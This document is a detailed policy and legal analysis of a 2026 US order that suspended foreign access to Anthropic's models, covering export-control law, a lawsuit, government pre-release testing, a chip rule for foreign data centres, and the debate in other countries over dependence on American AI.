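The most likely alternative law that Washington could have used is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which underlies many American sanctions. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control, which runs those sanctions, can regulate dealings in which a foreigner has an interest, and its Russia sanctions already cover certain cloud-based services. Access to a hosted model would more easily count as such a dealing than as an "export". But unlike the EAR, IEEPA has an amendment, named after Representative Howard Berman, that forbids the president to use the act against "informational materials", in order to protect the free flow of ideas across borders. A language model's answers are arguably informational materials.

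The other candidate is Executive Order 13873, on information and communications technology and services (ICTS). The president issued it under the same emergency powers to stop foreign adversaries from exploiting weaknesses in American networks. According to the Harvard analysis, it is a poor fit because it covers technology coming into the country. It also requires officials to decide that particular countries or persons are adversaries, and a ban on every foreigner involves no such decision. The sanctions office has no procedure like the "is informed" letter, which made the June order so fast.

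Commerce could also have added the models to its control list through a rule. In June 2026 the regulations still contained an entry for model weights, but BIS had decided not to enforce it.

### The Remote Access Security Act

In January 2026, five months before the letter, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to pass a bill that would give BIS authority over remote use. The Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) shows that the bill's sponsors believed existing law didn't provide this authority. Representative Mike Lawler, the Republican who wrote the bill, said that "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items". Representative Gabe Amo, a Democrat, said more cautiously that the laws do not "explicitly" cover it.

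The bill defines remote access as access by a foreign person, over the internet or another network, to an item somewhere else, if the Secretary of Commerce decides that using the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. It would add the term "remote access" throughout ECRA, including the paragraph on notices to individual companies. Speakers in the House talked mostly about Chinese firms that rent advanced chips in overseas data centres. Representative Michael Baumgartner said the bill was about persons from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China.

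The text is broader than his description. The definition lists no countries, and an item can be software or technology as well as a chip. If BIS could show that a model is a controlled item, the architect in Berlin would be covered. The nurse in Texas would apparently be covered too, because the definition depends on the user's nationality and on whether the item is in a different place from the user, not on whether a border separates them. The Secretary would have to inform two congressional committees of planned regulations but would not need their approval.

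Later legislators' opinions about an older statute would give a court only weak evidence of the law as it stood in June, and members who want a bill passed have a reason to describe existing law as full of gaps. It matters more that BIS itself had pressed for the bill. WilmerHale's lawyers infer that the bureau thought it needed a change in the statute before it could control remote access. A government lawyer who argued that ECRA already covered the use of a hosted model would have to explain why BIS had sought the bill.

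The bill went to the Senate's Banking Committee, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*. It had not become law by 18 November 2026, when WilmerHale published its note. If the Senate doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

### The Legion lawsuit

The only known court challenge to the June order came from a customer. Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. Some of its programmers were Canadians working from Canada, and they had lost access to Fable 5. The company's filing called the model "the latest tool at the center of its development", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

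Legion argued that the order went beyond what ECRA and IEEPA allow, and that treating cloud access as a release does not follow from the statute or the regulations. It also argued that the model's output is protected informational material. This last argument would matter mainly if the government later invoked IEEPA, which Lutnick had not relied on. According to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*, the company wanted the judge to set the order aside and planned to seek a preliminary ruling to stop its enforcement in the meantime.

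Anthropic did not join the case and said it was grateful to the administration for working to settle the matter. That is understandable, since the company was negotiating with the same officials for the return of its best product, but it left the legal challenge to a small customer with far less money.

The controls ended a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped its case. Its lawyers confirmed this in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published on 31 July. Shutzer, one of the lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The dismissal leaves that question unanswered. This could easily happen again, because an order that lasts 18 days will usually end before a judge can rule on its legality.

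### The rise and removal of the control on model weights

A week before the Biden administration left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule dealt with chip exports, but it also created the dormant entry in the control list, Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091, the first control on the weights of advanced AI models.

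According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, the control applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or steps of arithmetic. BIS believed that no existing model had reached that level but expected some to do so soon. Published weights were exempt, as were the weights of any closed model that had taken less training than the most powerful open-weight model, so the threshold would rise as open models improved. A company could also adapt an open-weight model and keep its version private without falling under the control, if the extra training took less than 10^25 operations or a tenth of the total, whichever was higher.

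Above that bar, exporters needed a licence for every country, and officials would apply a presumption of refusal for most destinations. BIS also claimed authority over weights that foreign companies produced with certain chips and computers covered by American rules. A French developer that trained a large enough closed model on such chips would have needed US permission to send its own weights abroad. The rule was milder than Lutnick's letter in exempting at least some deemed exports to permanent employees.

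The Biden administration's Diffusion Rule, the most ambitious export rule on AI up to then, controlled model weights but not the remote use of hosted models. A customer in Berlin could have kept using an American chatbot however strictly BIS enforced the rule.

Companies were due to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule from 15 May 2025. That month BIS announced that it would withdraw the rule, and Kessler told his enforcement staff to ignore it in the meantime, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports. The rule stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for another 18 months, although many commentators, including Rozenshtein, have described it as rescinded. To use it in June 2026, Lutnick would have had to revive a rule that his own department had condemned as a burden on American innovation, and it would still not have reached ordinary users.

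On 16 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a new rule about chips in overseas data centres. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), states that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) confirms that the new rule formally removes ECCN 4E091, along with the claim over weights trained abroad. The changes were due to take effect on publication, scheduled for 19 November.

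### Powers over models that remain

The EAR still covers model weights that have been removed from the control list. BIS can restrict an unlisted item because of its user or purpose, and section 744.22(b) applies to any item covered by the regulations. Lutnick withdrew the June controls because of BIS's new assessment of the "diversion risks", Fox Business reported, not because he accepted that he had lacked the authority to impose them. He or a successor could send the same letter to another developer. It would probably have a sound legal basis for restricting weights, whether they were sent to a foreign data centre or shared with a foreign engineer.

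BIS also kept a May 2025 warning that covers training models but not using them. BIS may add a foreign company to the Entity List, its list of restricted foreign parties, if the company trains a model for a firm headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo and the model could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

BIS has some room to write a new definition of "export." The Harvard paper argues that Congress, by long acquiescence, has accepted the bureau's power to define the term to include deemed exports. A public rule that treated access to certain hosted models as a release would be legally stronger than a private letter, because companies could comment on it and a court could examine its stated theory, but it would still have to fit the words of ECRA.

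In its November rule, BIS acted without Congress to restrict foreign data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese firms, departing from its old advice that such a service is outside the EAR. WilmerHale's lawyers doubt that the statute supports the whole rule. But BIS tied the control to American chips that have physically gone abroad, and it treats a change in how a data centre uses them as a new transfer of the hardware. When a model answers foreign customers from a server in Virginia, no chips go abroad. Just Security's essay suggests that until Congress or BIS writes a rule for that case, Commerce may only be able to use private, one-off orders like the one in June.

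## Other ways Washington limits who can use frontier models

Lutnick's letter was the harshest restriction Washington placed on a frontier model in 2026. Officials also limited access in other ways, most of which do not depend on the disputed reading of export law. They tested models before release, asked developers to hold models back, and helped decide which organisations got access first. In November they tightened control of the chips that models run on.

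### Testing before release

On 2 June, ten days before the letter, Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an executive order on AI and computer security. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a testing system, in consultation with the Commerce Department and several White House offices.

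The agencies had to develop classified tests of a model's hacking abilities and choose the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model has crossed it. The agencies also had to work with developers to design a voluntary framework that lets a company ask whether a model it is still building will be covered, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to select the "trusted partners" who will get it early.

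The order's 30-day period comes before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", though law firms and news reports often describe it as coming before public release. The public gets the model after the partners, and the order doesn't limit how long the partner stage can last, so an ordinary customer could wait much longer than a month. The order also doesn't define a trusted partner or mention foreign users.

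An earlier draft would have allowed 90 days. The Washington Times (2026) reports that companies feared a window that long would delay their products or stop them from sharing models with allied countries that run their own safety tests. According to press accounts, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks opposed the draft, while OpenAI supported it.

The White House has insisted that the system is voluntary. In a post quoted by the law firm King & Spalding in *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, it denied conducting "AI model oversight" and called such control government overreach. An official later told Axios that the order bars any mandatory federal licensing of AI releases.

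Trump's order says that nothing in its section on testing should be read as authorising a mandatory licence for new models. It does not forbid agencies to require one under other laws, and a later clause preserves their existing powers. Lutnick could therefore sign his letter ten days later without contradicting the order. A law firm's commentary on Mondaq (2026) raises the question of how voluntary the review can be, now that the government has used export controls on a developer that had shown it a model in advance. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form" but stresses the lasting processes it creates, including the classified tests.

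Outsiders know little about how the testing framework works. Officials finished it in August and invited companies to the White House to discuss it, but the official who confirmed this gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House had still not published it on 10 September. A hospital in Lyon that buys access to an American model can't find out whether the next version is being tested, or what result would worry the testers.

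Testing alone only makes that hospital wait, because it keeps the model it already uses. The order contains no penalty, so a developer can also end the process by releasing its model, though it might then receive a letter like Anthropic's.

### Requests without an order

The government's request to OpenAI came before the framework existed. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that in June two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the one for science and technology policy, asked the company to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of approved partners. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

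OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick on Wednesday 24 June. The Information reports that Altman told employees the same day that the government had asked for a staggered release and that agreeing was the best way to get a wide release as soon as possible. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model, and that the government had stepped in because it had "Mythos-like" abilities. OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic's shutdown, so the request was not simply a reaction to Fable 5.

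OpenAI began the limited release on 26 June. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), which introduced the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, the company said it had started with a small group at the government's request. It objected to making this a habit because doing so "keeps the best tools from users", including security teams and partners abroad. Fortune (2026) observed that OpenAI called its limit voluntary, whereas Anthropic had no choice.

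It is unclear how much say the government had over the partners. Axios called them government-approved, which implies that officials had a veto, but OpenAI said only that it had shared their participation with the government. If officials do have a veto, a foreign company hoping to join would have to convince Washington as well as OpenAI.

The limit ended after 13 days. CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and the company released the models to the public two days later. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) also quotes a White House official who denied this: "No such permission is required or granted." The official said companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

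Both statements can be true in a narrow sense. OpenAI needed no licence, and nobody has reported that officials threatened to require one. But the company delayed a product it wanted to sell, gave the government's request as a reason, and launched it after the government had tested it. At the time, its main rival's best public model had been offline for two weeks.

A request hurts users less than the June letter did. Nobody lost a model they had already built into their work, although customers who had planned around a late June launch had to wait. A request is also harder to challenge in court. Legion could sue over the letter because it was a decision by a government department. A customer waiting for GPT-5.6 would have had trouble identifying a government decision for a court to set aside, since officials maintained that the decision was OpenAI's.

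### Lists of approved organisations

The government's role in choosing which trusted partners can use a restricted model has varied. Anthropic wrote the list for Glasswing and the administration then approved it, while OpenAI gave the government the names for GPT-5.6. The government was most involved in the 26 June permission for Mythos 5, when Lutnick included the list in his letter. The June executive order would make such cooperation routine by inviting developers to choose partners with officials.

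Lists spare a provider from checking each user's nationality, though Anthropic seems to have prepared to do so. According to the commentary on Mondaq, the company changed its privacy policy during the shutdown to say that it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality, presumably to comply with the order.

People outside the listed organisations get no access, however harmless their purpose. A security researcher working alone in Nairobi has no employer through which to get access. A foreign bank might qualify, but neither Anthropic nor the government has published any criteria.

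An organisation can also lose access quickly. The government reportedly asked Anthropic to cut off a telecommunications firm but issued no public order. A firm in that position can appeal to the developer or lobby Washington, but it has no formal procedure to use.

More users get access when the developer or the government adds names to the list, or when either decides the model no longer needs one. Anthropic originally presented the restriction on Mythos as temporary, but it kept a list for Mythos 5 after releasing Fable 5 to the public.

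### Staged releases that companies choose

Developers had begun restricting their strongest hacking tools before the June order. OpenAI introduced its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 and expanded it in May. The Machine Herald (2026), drawing on other outlets' reports, describes three levels: a public model with standard restrictions, a version with looser filters for defensive work, and GPT-5.5-Cyber at the top. A few days earlier, Altman had dismissed Anthropic's similar restriction of Mythos as "fear-based marketing".

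No report attributes those access levels to a government request, and OpenAI had its own commercial and safety reasons for them. A company that sells hacking assistance to anyone risks being blamed for an attack. If it refuses all such requests, it loses security firms as customers. Separate levels let it serve those firms while keeping the riskiest functions from most users.

The motives are harder to separate with GPT-5.6, because OpenAI cited both the government's request and its own uncertainty about the model. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some components of an attack but did not assemble a complete working attack by itself, which kept it below the level that OpenAI calls critical. The company said it was phasing the release partly because benchmarks can't capture every way people might use a model. OpenAI might therefore have staged the launch even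 without the government's request, though its complaint about the government's process suggests it would have included more customers from the start.

The same announcement contained a third kind of limit, caused by hardware supply rather than safety concerns. OpenAI planned to offer a much faster version of Sol on chips made by Cerebras, at first only to selected customers while it added capacity.

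Who could have lifted a restriction is often the best clue to who is behind it. On Commerce's reading of the law, Anthropic could not have opened Mythos 5 to everyone in late June until Lutnick withdrew his controls. OpenAI was free to open GPT-5.6 at any time but waited for the tests. OpenAI appears to have decided the levels of its cyber programme alone.

Even this clue became less reliable after June, once developers had seen what BIS could do. A developer that fears a similar letter may restrict a model before anyone asks, then accurately describe the decision as its own. Outsiders can identify state pressure when there is a letter, or when a company reports a request, as OpenAI did. Otherwise, they can't tell whether the developer was worried about the model or about the government. A customer in Berlin or Nairobi loses the same functions either way, but complaining to the developer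 is unlikely to help if it acted out of fear of the government.

### Chips in foreign data centres

Washington can also limit access by restricting hardware. Even an open-weight model needs chips to run on, and most advanced chips are subject to American export rules. In November, BIS extended these rules to cover what owners do with the chips after delivery.

BIS publishes and enforces the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it and directed its release, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Trump ordered officials to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The rule took effect on 19 November, three days after its release, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

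Its main target is Chinese companies that rent American chips abroad because they can't easily import them. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), BIS's measure of computing power, to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargoed countries include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

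The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate by the technology site TechCrunch that 12 million TPP equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, which implies roughly 16,000 TPP per chip. In a January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) listed the H200 among chips rated below 21,000 TPP. At that ceiling, a data centre would need at least 572 H200s to pass the 12 million TPP threshold, so TechCrunch's estimate looks reasonable. A data centre with faster chips would need fewer of them.

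The threshold counts only the computing power that goes to the restricted companies. A data centre in Frankfurt with 20,000 H100s stays under it if it rents 300 of them to a Chinese company, while a much smaller centre that rents 800 to the same company does not. Operators can't avoid the threshold by splitting the work between buildings, because BIS adds together "linked" data centres, which share resources over a network.

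The restriction also covers indirect service. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, quotes BIS's explanation that the restriction covers a data centre whose customer is "providing SI models to a D:5 company". D:5 is the label for the group of embargoed countries. Suppose a Dutch firm rents chips in Sweden to run an open-weight model and sells the answers to a Chinese retailer. The chips it uses for that retailer could count towards the Swedish centre's total, although neither the Dutch firm nor the centre's operator is Chinese. This part of the rule comes closest to regulating the use of a model.

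The rule also covers chips already delivered. If a centre starts serving restricted companies above the threshold, its owner needs a licence for the change of use, as National Law Review (2026) explains. Centres that were already doing so on 19 November have until 17 February 2027 to get one or face future export restrictions. BIS reviews applications case by case. BIS exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which shops and social media sites use to suggest products or content, if the operator files a report.

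BIS also claims that some of this was illegal before November. It argues that its older ban on supplying chips "for" Chinese companies always covered data centres where such a company remotely used more than half of the computing power. It advises businesses that broke this rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another legal analysis, calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable. An operator that relied on a narrower reading must now either report conduct it thought was lawful or risk an investigation.

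A separate part of the rule applies regardless of who the data centre's customers are. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk that buyers will pass them on. About 40 countries already faced licence requirements for such chips, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). A separate version for the United Arab Emirates exempts deals that involve only entities approved in advance, Holland & Knight report. Commerce can add more countries, and it threatens penalties such as import restrictions against those that tolerate evasion.

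For the five countries, BIS exempts companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States from the licence requirement, as long as suppliers file monthly reports. An American cloud company can equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. BIS presents the requirement as a precaution against diversion. But the exemption gives American hosts an advantage in countries that might want data centres of their own, so it may increase the dependence on American providers that alarmed other governments in June.

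The chip rule doesn't at first affect ordinary customers of hosted American models. It affects them later, if a local company can't get the chips to run an alternative, or if a data centre drops a Chinese client to stay under the limit. A licence can solve the problem for one buyer. Removing the rule altogether could take much longer, judging by the Diffusion Rule, which was formally removed 18 months after BIS decided to abandon it.

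### Steps since September, and a comparison

No second order aimed at a named model had become public by early December 2026. This doesn't rule out a second order, because "is informed" letters normally stay private.

The administration's public steps since September have been about how companies supervise their models, and the published terms do not limit who may use them. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page on internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. In October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its members met the companies on 3 December and agreed on deadlines for the Accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)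 reports that each company is to form an internal monitoring team and hire an external auditor by the end of December.

The table sets the June letter beside the other measures, from the position of a user outside the United States.

| Measure | Who decides | How fast it takes effect | What a user abroad loses | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June letter to Anthropic | The Commerce Secretary, through BIS | At once; Anthropic switched the models off in under five hours | Models already in use | Commerce withdraws it, after 18 days for Fable 5 |
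| Testing before release | The developer chooses to take part; the NSA director decides which models are covered | Before launch, with up to 30 days of government access | Time, while waiting for a new model | The developer releases the model |
| Informal request | White House offices ask and the developer agrees | Within days, before launch | Early access to a new model, for 13 days with GPT-5.6 | The developer opens access, in practice once officials are satisfied |
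| List of approved organisations | The developer, the government or both | At once for anyone left off or removed | The whole model, unless an employer is on the list | Someone adds the organisation or drops the list |
| Staged release by the company | The developer, sometimes anticipating the government | At launch | The riskiest functions, or the whole model for a time | The developer widens access |
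| November chip rule | BIS, under a rule written by the Treasury and the National Security Council | Three days after release; 90 days for data centres already serving restricted companies | Chips for running models locally, or rented computing power | BIS grants a licence or changes the rule |

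## The case that reliance on American models is a strategic danger

After the June shutdown, many politicians outside the United States concluded that relying on American models is dangerous, whatever Washington's reasons were. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, told Reuters that Europe could not keep building its technology "on access that can be switched off overnight by a foreign government". In the same report, carried by The Straits Times, Christophe Grudler spoke of a real kill switch and said the Americans were "more than willing to use it".

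*The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and the internet and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug everyone else. Semafor's *US' Mythos restrictions heighten EU tech fears* quotes a French far-right leader making much the same point, so the view is not confined to one political camp.

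The Economist editorial reprinted in The Straits Times expected the ban to be brief, but argued that it mattered because it proved the president could decide who in the world gets to use the best AI. The editorial said the American government now controlled access to frontier models and to most of the computing power that runs them. Countries that already plan for an unreliable America in defence and trade, it argued, would now have to do the same in AI.

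AI companies outside the United States drew the same lesson, and they stood to benefit commercially from it. Sung Kim, chief executive of the South Korean developer Upstage, told reporters in Seoul that AI had become "a strategic national asset", and that the United States and China could withdraw it whenever they liked. He wanted Korea to become as self-reliant as possible. The Next Web's *Anthropic curbs make the case for sovereign AI, Upstage chief says* notes that his company exists to serve that goal. Upstage takes part in a government programme to build national models, and Asia Tech Review's *Anthropic puts sovereign AI on Asia's agenda* mentions rumours of a stock market listing at $3.3 billion.

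During the shutdown, Sakana AI in Tokyo and 360 Security in Beijing launched products that they presented as alternatives to the missing models, according to The Next Web's *A Tokyo startup and a Beijing security firm just launched AI tools* (2026). In Europe, many calls for home-grown AI centred on Mistral, a French developer that was reportedly trying to raise $3.5 billion at the time. The firms' commercial interests are a good reason to doubt their claims about how well their products replace American ones. But those interests have little bearing on whether other countries depend on American models, and people with nothing to sell also say they do.

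### From one order to a lasting cost

The argument starts from Washington's power to cut off access to American models. *Dependence Day?* (2026), a note from the French AI and Digital Council, which advises the French government, describes the shutdown as the moment when an often-invoked threat materialised. There had been earlier American cut-offs, such as Adobe's suspension of its services in Venezuela in 2019, but the Council considers this one a significant further step because it made access to the best language models conditional. It still thinks a large or lasting cut-off of ordinary services, such as office software, is unlikely.

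Critics also object to the way Washington used the power. Foreign users had no warning, and no published rule set out what would trigger an order. Officials say they pressed Anthropic for hours first, but that didn't help the company's customers. *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* (Sevenard and Cook, 2026) reports that the European Commission has since made a broader complaint, acknowledging in its July action plan on cybersecurity that the availability of the most advanced AI often depends on opaque processes. Without stated criteria, a foreign government can't work out how to keep its access.

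The order did not exempt allies. Samsung Electronics and South Korea's internet security agency had received access to Mythos earlier in June, according to The Korea Times' *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (2026), but the order covered them too. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards, yet British users also lost the model. *US Access Ban on Anthropic's Fable/Mythos 5*, from the German think tank cep, concludes that Washington asserted strategic control over frontier AI towards allies as well as competitors.

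This point is weaker because Americans lost the models too, since Anthropic could not separate them from other users. The partial reopening is better evidence, because American institutions were using Mythos 5 again while other partners, including those abroad, still waited. The argument also doesn't depend on Washington having meant to hurt its allies. *The Anthropic episode*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, finds no sign of a deliberate blow against Europe but accepts that the dependency is real.

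Washington may not have to use the power again to benefit from it. In *America is risking its biggest asset*, former US trade representative Michael Froman gives the example of rare earths, minerals used in products from car seats to missiles. China processes 90% of the world's supply, and Froman writes that the mere threat of withholding them helped push the United States to back down from a 145% general tariff on China. The threat was believable because China had already restricted some exports in April 2025. Since June, an American threat to withdraw AI models would be believable for the same reason.

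On this view, the threat of a cutoff harms a government that takes it seriously, even while every model stays on. *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Brussels had to negotiate with the White House to regain access for European bodies, including the EU's own cybersecurity agency. Officials who have to ask Washington for a security tool have a reason to be careful in their next argument with it about tariffs or the regulation of American platforms. Companies are affected too, because buyers must now consider the politics of the country a model comes from. *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide* (Harvey, 2026) found this worry among customers within days. The harm is hard to verify, though, because a government that held back out of caution would rarely admit it.

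### Weaponized interdependence

Two political scientists, Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, described this kind of power seven years before the shutdown. In the interview *Henry Farrell and Abe Newman on Weaponized Interdependence* (Krugman, 2026), Farrell explains that the idea grew out of their earlier book on privacy disputes between the United States and the European Union. That work led them to SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange payments across borders.

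Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, argue that global networks tend to become centralised. Newcomers gain most by connecting where others already are, so most traffic passes through a few hubs. SWIFT, the interbank messaging network, had about 500 member firms in 22 countries in 1977, and by 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. The banks that founded it wanted efficiency, but their success gave governments a point of control. A state can exploit a hub if it has legal or physical authority over the hub and institutions that can make the operators obey. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its place in a network "to gain a bargaining advantage over others".

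Farrell and Newman distinguish two ways of using a hub. The chokepoint effect is the ability to cut others off from the network or punish them for using it. The panopticon effect, named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building where a few people can watch everyone else, is the ability to collect information as it passes through. They found that the United States could do both in banking when its allies agreed, but could only collect information on the internet, because it lacked the domestic institutions to make the companies under its authority cut other states out.

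In June, Commerce appeared to find the missing institution in the "is informed" letter. Hosted models fit the chokepoint half of the theory better than the internet did in 2019, because a few companies under American law run the leading models and Washington has shown that it can make one of them stop. But that fit depends on a letter whose legal basis is doubtful. If a court rejected Commerce's reading of export law, Washington would need a new statute, such as the Remote Access Security Act, or another legal route.

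Unlike a bank that wants to leave SWIFT, a customer can also leave a hosted model without persuading thousands of others to move. A bank uses SWIFT because other banks do, while a hospital's model works just as well if no other hospital uses it. Farrell told Japan Spotlight that weaponized interdependence exists only when a country has no real choice but to use the network and someone else controls the hub. If the country could find or create another supplier, he would call the pressure ordinary hard bargaining. By that test, American models are a chokepoint only for tasks that other models can't do well enough.

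The panopticon half has attracted less attention since June, though hosted models may fit it better. A provider has to process every prompt to answer it, and Anthropic's classifiers already check exchanges for signs of harm. People put contracts, program code and unfinished plans into prompts. Farrell and Newman describe how American law let the government compel technology companies to hand over records about foreigners under a surveillance programme called PRISM. A similar demand to an AI provider could reveal a great deal, unless the provider had deleted the records. Users could keep their access and might never learn of the demand.

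None of this shows that officials read foreigners' prompts. But Anthropic promised on 30 June to tell the government about significant patterns of misuse, which would give officials limited information about how people use its models. A state worried about surveillance would have to move sensitive work off American services even if it were sure of keeping access.

Farrell and Newman also argued that the more a powerful state exploits its position, the more others will try to leave the network or build around it. They considered allies defecting the greatest risk to American power, because European countries control important hubs or could credibly build alternatives.

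### Three fears and their remedies

Critics of American control often treat three fears as one: suddenly losing a model, being permanently limited to a weaker version, and being pressured in unrelated disputes. Each would justify a different response from a state.

In June most people worried about suddenly losing access. In *Europe has a chance to take control of its AI future*, the commentator Bjorn Hovland imagines bank customers unable to reach their deposits and airlines unable to fly. The actual shutdown was far milder, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and Anthropic's other models kept working. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* predicts that losing Fable 5 will be a modest drag on Europe's economy in the short run, and that the drag will compound only if the restrictions last and the gap between American models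 and the alternatives widens considerably.

This fear justifies precautions like those a state takes against power cuts. A government could require hospitals, banks and grid operators to keep a tested substitute, ideally an open-weight model on machines they control. A second American provider would help if Washington restricted one company, but not if it restricted them all. Hosting American services in domestic data centres would not be enough either. The French AI and Digital Council accepts that hosting them in France might help in negotiations, but says it would not prevent a cut-off. A country could take all these precautions without building a frontier model.

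Limiting access to American models rather than cutting it off would do harm more slowly. The Economist expects a hierarchy in which the United States keeps the best abilities for itself, allies may get the next best, and the rest of the world buys a deliberately limited model. It compares this to America keeping the F-22 fighter for itself and selling its allies the F-35. The first 12 trusted partners for Mythos were all American, which is a mild precedent for such a hierarchy.

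A substitute kept for emergencies would not solve this problem, because it would probably be weaker than the version allies already had. Whether the gap matters depends on the work. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, asked whether closing a gap of a few percentage points would justify the cost of an all-out race. It clearly would not for drafting letters, but it might in computer security, where finding one extra flaw can decide an attack. The gap could therefore justify paying for frontier research in a few fields, or negotiating guaranteed access to current versions. The French Council goes further, calling for Europe to develop its own frontier models and reserve part of its publicly funded computing capacity for them.

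Washington could also use access to AI to apply pressure in unrelated disputes. Edward Fishman, of the Council on Foreign Relations, told Reuters that Europeans feared becoming so reliant on American models that the United States could use them "as an economic weapon". Salla traced the mistrust to Trump's threats against countries such as Denmark, from which he has demanded Greenland. In The Economist's view, AI could become a more important lever than trade, military alliances or the dollar.

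A tested substitute also helps against pressure, because a government that can bear a cut-off can refuse a demand. But the fear of pressure also gives a state reason to control something the United States needs. Europe's best candidate is ASML, the Dutch company that alone makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. In *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot*, a post in his newsletter Programmable Mutter, Farrell points out that American pressure already stops ASML from selling those machines to China. He also quotes an ASML vice-president who reacted to the word "choke point" by saying, "I don't want to be choked." ASML's value as a counter-threat is therefore limited, since Europe could threaten to withhold the machines only by putting its most important technology company at the centre of the fight.

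### The price of independence

The most serious objection comes from people who accept the danger but think full independence is unaffordable. Hovland mentions an estimate that it would cost €4 trillion with no guarantee of success, though he attributes it only to "some analysts". The Economist puts America's computing power at perhaps 15 times Europe's, with much more investment under way. Francesca Musiani, a researcher at France's National Centre for Scientific Research, says in Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* that most European firms put productivity and competitive performance ahead of full sovereignty.

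Spending more on European AI may not reduce dependence on American models. Kaltheuner and Saari (2026), in *Europe's AI Sovereignty Problem Runs Far Deeper Than Frontier Access*, describe Lovable, a Swedish company worth $6.6 billion whose product builds websites and apps from a conversation. Lovable sends its users' prompts to models made by Anthropic and Google. Public support for such companies could strengthen European businesses while increasing their use of American models.

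Most people who see this reliance as a danger say that full independence isn't necessary. Ballesteros and Lundblad (2026), in *Keeping Europe's Technological Choices Open*, argue that Europe's choices will depend on the capacities it builds now. Al-Eqtisadiah's *نقاط الاختناق والتبعيات الاقتصادية* ("Choke Points and Economic Dependencies"), an article by economists who study coercion through trade and finance, gives the economic reasoning for this. They argue that a dominant supplier's power falls much faster than its market share. When the supplier controls 95% of the market, its target has no workable alternative and must accept its terms, but at 85% the target has enough of an alternative to refuse. They write that an alternative provider with 10% of the market can counter much of the pressure on a medium-sized economy. Their main example is finance, where Russia's preparations after 2014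 weakened the sanctions of 2022, but they extend the reasoning to AI.

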